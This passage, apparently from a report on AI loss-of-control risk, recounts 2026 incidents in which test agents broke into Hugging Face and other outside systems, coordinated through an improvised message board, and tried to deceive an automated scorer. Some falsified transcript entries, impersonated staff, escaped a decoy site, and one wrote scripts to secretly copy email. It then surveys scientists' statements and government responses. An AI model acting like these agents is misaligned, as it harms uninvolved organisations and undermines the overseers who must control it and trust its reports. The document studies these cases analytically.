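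A convincing test would also look for subtler behaviour than blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that neither of the self-preservation studies it reviewed examined whether models gather resources or take precautions long before any threat appears. A system with a lasting goal should do these things whenever they are useful, by whatever means are available, and should keep doing them after further training on unrelated work. A model that was only playing a role would need a new prompt to do so in each situation.

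## Incidents involving real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The attack is the best documented of several incidents that year in which agents entered real systems without permission. It also avoids one weakness of the blackmail and shutdown experiments, because OpenAI designed the test only to measure how well the agents could hack, not to see whether they would misbehave.

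### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a secret text that proves the break-in worked. Agents were told they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to find the limits of the models' ability, so it ran them without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products. It relied instead on isolation, which was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

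In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, and that some may be impossible. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. While looking for other ways to pass, they found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

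On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several of its computer clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July.

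OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own systems. It linked this to the Hugging Face breach the next day and told the public on 21 July. It had missed earlier chances to step in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software store, and OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

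### What the agents were trying to do

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company, and examined about 1,300 transcripts. These included the reasoning the models write out before they act. This reasoning is the main evidence of the agents' motives, but it may not fully explain their behaviour.

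Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have produced the correct flag. But they had also concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

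Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for answers. Many agents evidently wanted both, but those that had already decided their task was impossible had little reason to look for a solution.

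The agents broke into another company in case a scorer checked their transcripts for improper methods. OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours.

They also acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A few held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would manipulate a real person. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Of all the agents, between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.

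This fits poorly with Heylighen's argument that language models pick up human values along with their knowledge. The agents could state the rule that applied to them, but nearly all broke it when it got in the way of passing the test. Their behaviour illustrates Carlsmith's distinction between understanding a value and acting on it.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator powers over the computer and changed the time. The training process counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

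This is reward hacking, as in the boat-racing game, but the agents applied what they had learned far outside the setting where they learned it. Cooperation seems to have spread similarly. OpenAI had trained its models to share work through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to agents with separate tasks and no such tool.

OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, agents doing the same test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. This resembles the Google DeepMind result in which a clearer instruction ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown. But OpenAI made the measurement itself and designed it after learning what had gone wrong.

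### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations in incidents going back to April. *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a list by the Nigerian newspaper Tribune Online, says that an outside company's misconfigured test environment had let the models onto the internet. It also says that in May one of Google's Gemini models got out of a misconfigured test and entered the systems of three companies. In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

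*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 9 October. Its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A week later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the new OpenAI cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", although it had taken months to discover them.

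In October, agents also probed the website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capability index that Cunningham and colleagues used. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, on the Russian site andreyex.ru, summarises the accounts published by Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs, the company running the agents. Trajectory Labs had told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly ordered them never to give up. The agents looked for administrators' login details and posed as staff. When the experimenters moved them to a copy of the site, some noticed and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

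Compared with the attack on Hugging Face, this last case is weaker evidence that training had gone wrong. The agent had strict orders never to stop and no way to succeed, so it was at least partly doing what it was told.

### How well the cases fit Price's claim

Price said that machines could do harm without malice, because their interests didn't include people. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first half of this claim well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were working toward a passing score, and Hugging Face's interest in keeping its data private counted for very little against that goal.

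The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Australian who lost a place on a gym's waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant. The assistant presumably didn't act out of hostility. Furze argues that people should worry about the year's incidents precisely because none of them involved a rogue AI.

The attack also provides some evidence of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents sampled, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining login details or shared infrastructure, which could be useful for many purposes. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines for much the same reason.

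Omohundro also expected the robot to protect itself, but here the agents behaved differently. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs but might produce information for the others. One with plenty of time left decided that its prospects were close to zero and that a sacrifice was rational. Another passed its notes to an agent with the same task and much more time. This fits Bostrom's point that survival matters less to a program with copies. Their behaviour counts against the idea that such systems already have a general wish to stay in operation.

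The incident falls short of Price's claim in other ways. No agent is known to have had an aim that lasted beyond the test. The agent that had coordinated much of the work stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection with the test. An agent seeking power would have had strong reason to keep its access. The agents took control of computers but didn't try to gain power over people. They learned to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, but the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small trials of a method for deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators saw only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans, though they could not rule out subtler attempts.

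In a later case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, but writing them doesn't look like excessive zeal for a task. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it wasn't sure. This is a single case, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have examined it.

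### Engineering failure or loss of control

Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He thought that the agents did exactly what people asked, and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

The record supports much of this. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm, and the company restarted it two days after finding that an intruder had taken over the software store. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also thinks basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. She adds that talk of machines with intentions suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products sound powerful.

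LeCun is wrong, though, that the agents did exactly what they were asked. The instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, and many of them noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Better containment would have kept them from succeeding, but not from trying. OpenAI had a reason to blame the test's security rather than the model, yet it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

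Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, called the attack a "wake-up call". In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, he says controlled tests had shown for months that agents will cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended, and that the attack was a real-world example. He expects more such incidents if companies carry on as they are.

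Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, replied that it is a mistake to call the agent reckless. She argued that software has only the purposes that its developers' specifications, incentives and tests create, so deceptive behaviour is evidence that the developer's precautions were inadequate. She wants the law to require companies to test their systems and report incidents, and to hold them liable for foreseeable harm.

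Dignum's argument is mostly about who should answer for the damage, and it is persuasive on that point but less reassuring about the danger. Wiener's bottle factory had no purposes of its own either, and it still bankrupted its owner. If developers' incentives can produce agents that break into other companies, developers either don't yet know how to choose incentives that won't or aren't taking enough care to do so.

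Stuart Russell went further than Bengio. In India in November, he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, because the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel had defined loss of control that September as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

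Whether the July attack counts as a loss of control depends on how long the loss has to last. For about a week, nobody at OpenAI was effectively directing or constraining the agents. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test and, early on 20 July, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. People could still switch the system off, so this was not a loss of control in the strong sense that worries Russell and Bengio most.

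The attack was closer to the failure Wiener had warned of, in which a machine acts too fast for people to intervene in time. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI didn't notice until six days after the attack ended. Both sides of the dispute can accept that description. LeCun expects engineers to close the gap between the agents' speed and people's response with better monitoring and containment, while Bengio and Russell expect it to widen as the agents become more capable. One summer's incidents are too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

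### Missing information

Most of the known cases began in tests, several of which were misconfigured. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards, set impossible tasks and let some agents work for days. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's assistant behaves, though companies will presumably keep testing their most capable models under similar conditions.

The independent inquiry had a limited scope. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove confidential information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. LeCun and Bengio most need evidence on these points. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

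The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found it unreliable and too ready to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The public knows about most other incidents only from the company's own account. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the first harmful action, and only 24 per cent fully explained the cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in making them look serious, but other evidence also suggests that the record is incomplete. *OpenAI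 responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) recounts how Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed.

There is also no good measure of how often agents behave well. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If there were 20,000 or more, the 1,200 on the message board made up at most 6 per cent. Yet more than 90 per cent of those on the board during the attack joined in. This suggests that few agents misbehaved in this way, but that those which did were very easily led. For the other incidents, there is no public count of the runs in which nothing happened. The 59 cases could therefore mean that agents often misbehave in a few badly designed tests, or that they hardly ever misbehave in a vast number of ordinary uses.

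## Statements by scientists and responses by governments, 2017 to 2026

By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, scientists had been signing joint statements about advanced AI for more than a decade. In the open letter of 2015, they mentioned only "pitfalls" and called for research. In some later statements they named human extinction as a possible result, and in others they called for a halt to some kinds of development. The heads of the leading companies signed a warning of extinction but did not sign the calls for a halt.

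### From principles to a warning of extinction

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico meeting with one at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. Price, Rees and Tallinn gave talks or appeared on panels, according to CSER (2017). The meeting led to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23. Most concern matters such as privacy and sharing the benefits of AI, but a few are close to Price's subject. Under these, designers should ensure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values for as long as the systems run, and should keep any system that can improve or copy itself under strict control. People should also avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, because experts disagree. Months earlier, the AI100 report had called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible.

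The signatories wanted planning for existential risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", meaning the size of a danger multiplied by its probability. Two researchers who put the chance of extinction at one in a million and one in ten could therefore both sign, although they would disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much effort the rule required. California legislators later quoted the principles in a resolution, which is available in the legislation database LegiScan.

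The next major statement, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was much less cautious. It appeared in March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Price, Omohundro and Selman, a co-chair of the sceptical panel of 2009.

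According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The companies did not pause. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he had doubted a worldwide pause was possible but signed on the first day because the letter would raise awareness.

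Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Price had made much the same complaint in 2012.

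The sentence contains no probability and no account of how AI might cause extinction. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it without believing that machines would have dangerous goals. The press release therefore went too far in claiming that the signatures established extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures did show that many leading researchers were willing to name the danger in public, which hardly any had done in 2015.

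### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but obviously no longer did.

His reasons came from comparing language models with the brain, which he had tried to understand and imitate for decades. He told *MIT Technology Review* that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He had long assumed that brains learned better than his artificial networks, but he now suspected the reverse. Thousands of identical copies of a digital system can also each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging connection strengths, whereas people have to explain things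 to one another in words.

Like Selman's reasons in 2015, these support the prediction that machines will become very capable, but not that they will be hostile or indifferent. Hinton's argument about goals was a version of instrumental convergence. He expected that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would find that more control helped with almost everything. Thorstad's objections therefore apply to Hinton's argument too.

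Yoshua Bengio had thought that machines with human-level ability were between a few decades and a century away. In July 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he now considered a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He already knew the arguments about loss of control, and has since suggested that he was slow to take them seriously partly because researchers want to believe their work is good for society.

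Neither man had an obvious reason to question his life's work, which makes their testimony more informative than most. But LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind. He doesn't think language models will lead to human-level intelligence, so their progress gave him little reason to worry sooner.

### The case in *Science*

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which gave the argument that the one-sentence statement had left out. They argued that flawed rewards and gaps in training could leave a system with an unintended goal. A capable enough system might then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across networks so that nobody could stop it. *Science* published the article in May 2024.

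They also described how people could lose control without any scheming by machines. Once AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that checks all their decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. If companies, governments and armies all give in to this pressure, they could voluntarily hand over most important decisions. Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence doesn't apply to this version, because competition between people would be enough to transfer power. The argument is weakest where it assumes that people couldn't take back control of the decisions when they saw bad results.

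Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under their proposals, developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do, and governments would need the power to license the most capable systems or halt their development. The rules would tighten automatically when systems reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so people who disagreed about the pace of AI could still support them. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies.

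The article, which Russell called a consensus paper, set out what 25 people who had chosen to write together agreed on. They acknowledged that researchers in general did not agree on how such risks would arise. That September another group of scientists proposed an international body to make states adopt minimum precautions, including registration of AI models and "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger action), as Fortune (2024) reported.

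### Prohibition, pacing and containment

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a much stronger demand than a six-month pause. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories who agree on little else, such as President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter.

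Even the signatories described the statement differently. One, writing in Asia Times, said it unequivocally called for a global ban. Russell said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the statement's word "prohibition", although the prohibition would end once researchers and the public were satisfied. Satisfying them could take decades, because experts disagree widely in surveys, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

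Employees of the leading AI companies published a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it did not ask for a stop or a pause. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison described it on his weblog.

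Their reason for turning to the government is the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced, but a company that raced alone would gain 4 and leave its rival with 1. Whatever the rival does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Promising to slow down doesn't solve the problem unless each company can check that the other is keeping its promise.

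The signatories agreed on little beyond the need to prepare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Another commentator used LinkedIn's staff figures to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. Many of the most senior researchers had signed.

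Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) thought the letter far too gentle. It opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers were having that argument about it. Mowshowitz shared much of Soares's fear but defended the vague wording because it had attracted more signatories, and more important ones. He is probably right, but the wording also makes it impossible to tell how many signatories agree with Soares.

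Two of the signatories, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, wrote a paper that September with Hinton and Bengio, the companies' best-known outside critics.

In October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, responded to the summer's incidents in a letter. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) explained that they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who helped draft the letter, told the Canadian news site BetaKit in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the scientists had consulted people in AI and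 computer security.

LeCun did not sign, although he had blamed the incidents on leaky test environments. He may have objected to the proposed regulator, since he considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Companies could also discuss cyberattacks without discussing loss of control. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from that August, warns that AI will make attacks more widespread and sophisticated, but adds that AI also helps defenders.

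| Date | Statement | Signatories | Danger named | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | More than 5,000 people, including about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Planning in proportion to the risk; strict control of self-improving systems |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | More than 31,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | Loss of control of civilisation; machines that might "replace us" | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
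| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hundreds of experts, including Hinton, Bengio and three heads of AI companies | Extinction | A "global priority", with no specific measure |
| May 2024 | *Science* article | 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | "Marginalization or extinction of humanity" | A third of research budgets for safety and ethical use; licensing and the power to halt development |
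| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | More than 130,000 people by 2026, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | None in the statement itself | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,300 company employees, including Amodei and Pachocki | Progress "beyond our ability to understand or control" | American support for developing ways to slow AI |
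| October 2026 | Containment letter | About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio | Escapes from tests and more damaging cyberattacks | An international body for containment standards and incident reports |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which committed them to no specific action. None of them signed the pause letter or the call for a prohibition, both of which asked everyone to stop together. Their competitive position explains why they wouldn't stop alone, but not why they didn't sign. They may have thought the demands unworkable or premature, or wanted to keep building.

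### Scientists who reject the warnings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like other important technologies such as electricity and the internet, will change society over decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes could do serious harm to be just as slow to rely on AI.

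They also distinguish a machine's intelligence from its power. People can limit what even a very clever machine can do through restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They find the usual stories about misaligned machines implausible because a machine that took orders far too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They think governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of extinction, because no past cases or accepted theory support the estimates.

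Slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection if the danger starts inside AI companies, which use their own systems almost immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* addresses this scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also slows down when it depends on results from the outside world, as Cunningham and his co-authors' model allows. The attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to answer. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI had resumed the test despite clear signs of trouble, which counts against the expectation that companies will wait for proof of reliability. But the attack also supports their confidence in ordinary security, because better isolation would have prevented it.

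In November 2025 they and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, published a list of shared conclusions. Both sides agreed that a machine far more capable than existing ones would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Their dispute is therefore narrower than their titles suggest, and is mostly about whether such machines are coming soon.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the idea that a machine could plan better than any person yet fail to understand what people want. She argued in The New York Times in 2019 that intelligence cannot be separated from common sense, goals and values in the way this idea requires. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark, and she said the case for an existential threat relied on speculation, not scientific evidence.

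The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens her earlier objection, because the agents understood that the company was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. A machine can evidently understand what people want and still act against it. Her complaint about evidence was stronger in 2023, before anyone had discovered emergent misalignment or reported agents breaking into companies. She could still fairly say that these findings show systems misbehaving but fall well short of showing a threat to humanity's existence.

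The psychologist Gary Marcus is an unusual critic because he signed the pause letter. He has long doubted that language models alone will lead to AGI, and in 2023 he wrote that the risk from AI was not the same as the risk from AGI. He worried more that companies were giving unreliable systems to millions of people, some of them criminals. Supporters of Price's argument can accept most of this, since Price also worried about "dumb optimizers" and the dangerous machines Wiener described were no cleverer than their owners. Unreliability makes a permanent loss of human control less likely, because a machine that often makes basic mistakes would struggle to keep power, but it also makes smaller disasters more likely.

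### Whether companies gain from the warnings

Critics have also questioned the motives behind these warnings. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported in November 2026 that sceptics still expected such fears to produce rules that favoured the largest firms. A safety test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but it could close a start-up. An international agreement to slow development might also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

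Companies can thus profit from the warnings, but that doesn't explain why so many people outside the companies agree. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Bengio is a university professor. The article in *Science* also proposes much that a company would dislike, including legal liability for foreseeable harm and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to focus their most urgent scrutiny on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and to spare small, predictable models. That would reduce the burden on start-ups that build such small models, but not on a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

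The objection is stronger against the companies' own statements. Their leaders gave up nothing by signing the extinction statement, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to prepare for a slowdown that may never happen. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. People who suspect the companies' motives have a reason to discount their testimony and look at the experiments and incidents instead.

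### What governments did

The first international agreement to mention the danger was the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes. They did not mention extinction, and they promised to cooperate but accepted no binding limits.

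The summit also led to regular scientific reviews chaired by Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report found early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but not at the level needed, and noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was.

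By then the American government had changed course. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, to emphasise crime and national security. According to TVW, Trump also signed orders to limit regulation of AI by individual states and stressed the importance of beating China.

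His administration nevertheless restricted particular models in 2026. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials acted because of what the models could do, and a government can do that without any view about machines' goals, much as it controls missile exports.

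After the attack on Hugging Face, the companies went further than the government required. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop alone despite competition, at least briefly and to repair a known fault. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months while its rivals carried on.

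Trump rejected calls for limits. In September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, as Reuters noted. Developers also voluntarily let American intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. The 400 scientists argued in their letter that voluntary commitments were not enough.

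Other governments disagreed about whether they needed new rules. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This made independent testing easier but did not require anyone to act on the results.

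### Respectable but disputed

By 2026 the subject had become respectable, which had been Price's aim in 2012. Scientists could still dismiss the danger, but no longer as a worry of outsiders. Heads of AI companies had signed a warning about extinction, governments had named problems of control in an international declaration, and a co-chair of the sceptical 2009 panel had called for a pause.

Scientists still did not agree on how likely this is. Most of the joint statements attracted broad support partly because they left out probabilities, and people who quote the surveys often overstate how much researchers agreed. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that AI researchers' median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His summary, like Gizmodo's report on the 2023 survey, leaves out disempowerment and makes the median sound like a shared view.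 TVW also reported LeCun's opinion that the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown.

Governments can act without resolving this disagreement if the measures require little sacrifice. An official who put the risk at 1 per cent and one who put it at 50 could both support a register of incidents, which would also help prevent ordinary accidents. They would probably disagree about prohibiting superintelligence, which could mean giving up new medicines and an advantage over rival countries. Governments have mostly chosen the less demanding measures, which is good evidence that officials consider loss of control worth preparing for, but not that they expect it.

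## Public opinion and the effect of warnings

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Far fewer rated the risk as high, and in a poll that spring, hardly any counted AI among their most important political issues. News reports often fail to distinguish between these answers, which makes the public sound either terrified or indifferent.

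### Polls from 2015 to 2026

Monmouth University (2023) has twice asked Americans how worried they are that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In April 2015, 44 per cent of 1,005 adults were very or somewhat worried, compared with 55 per cent of 805 adults in January 2023. The later poll has a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

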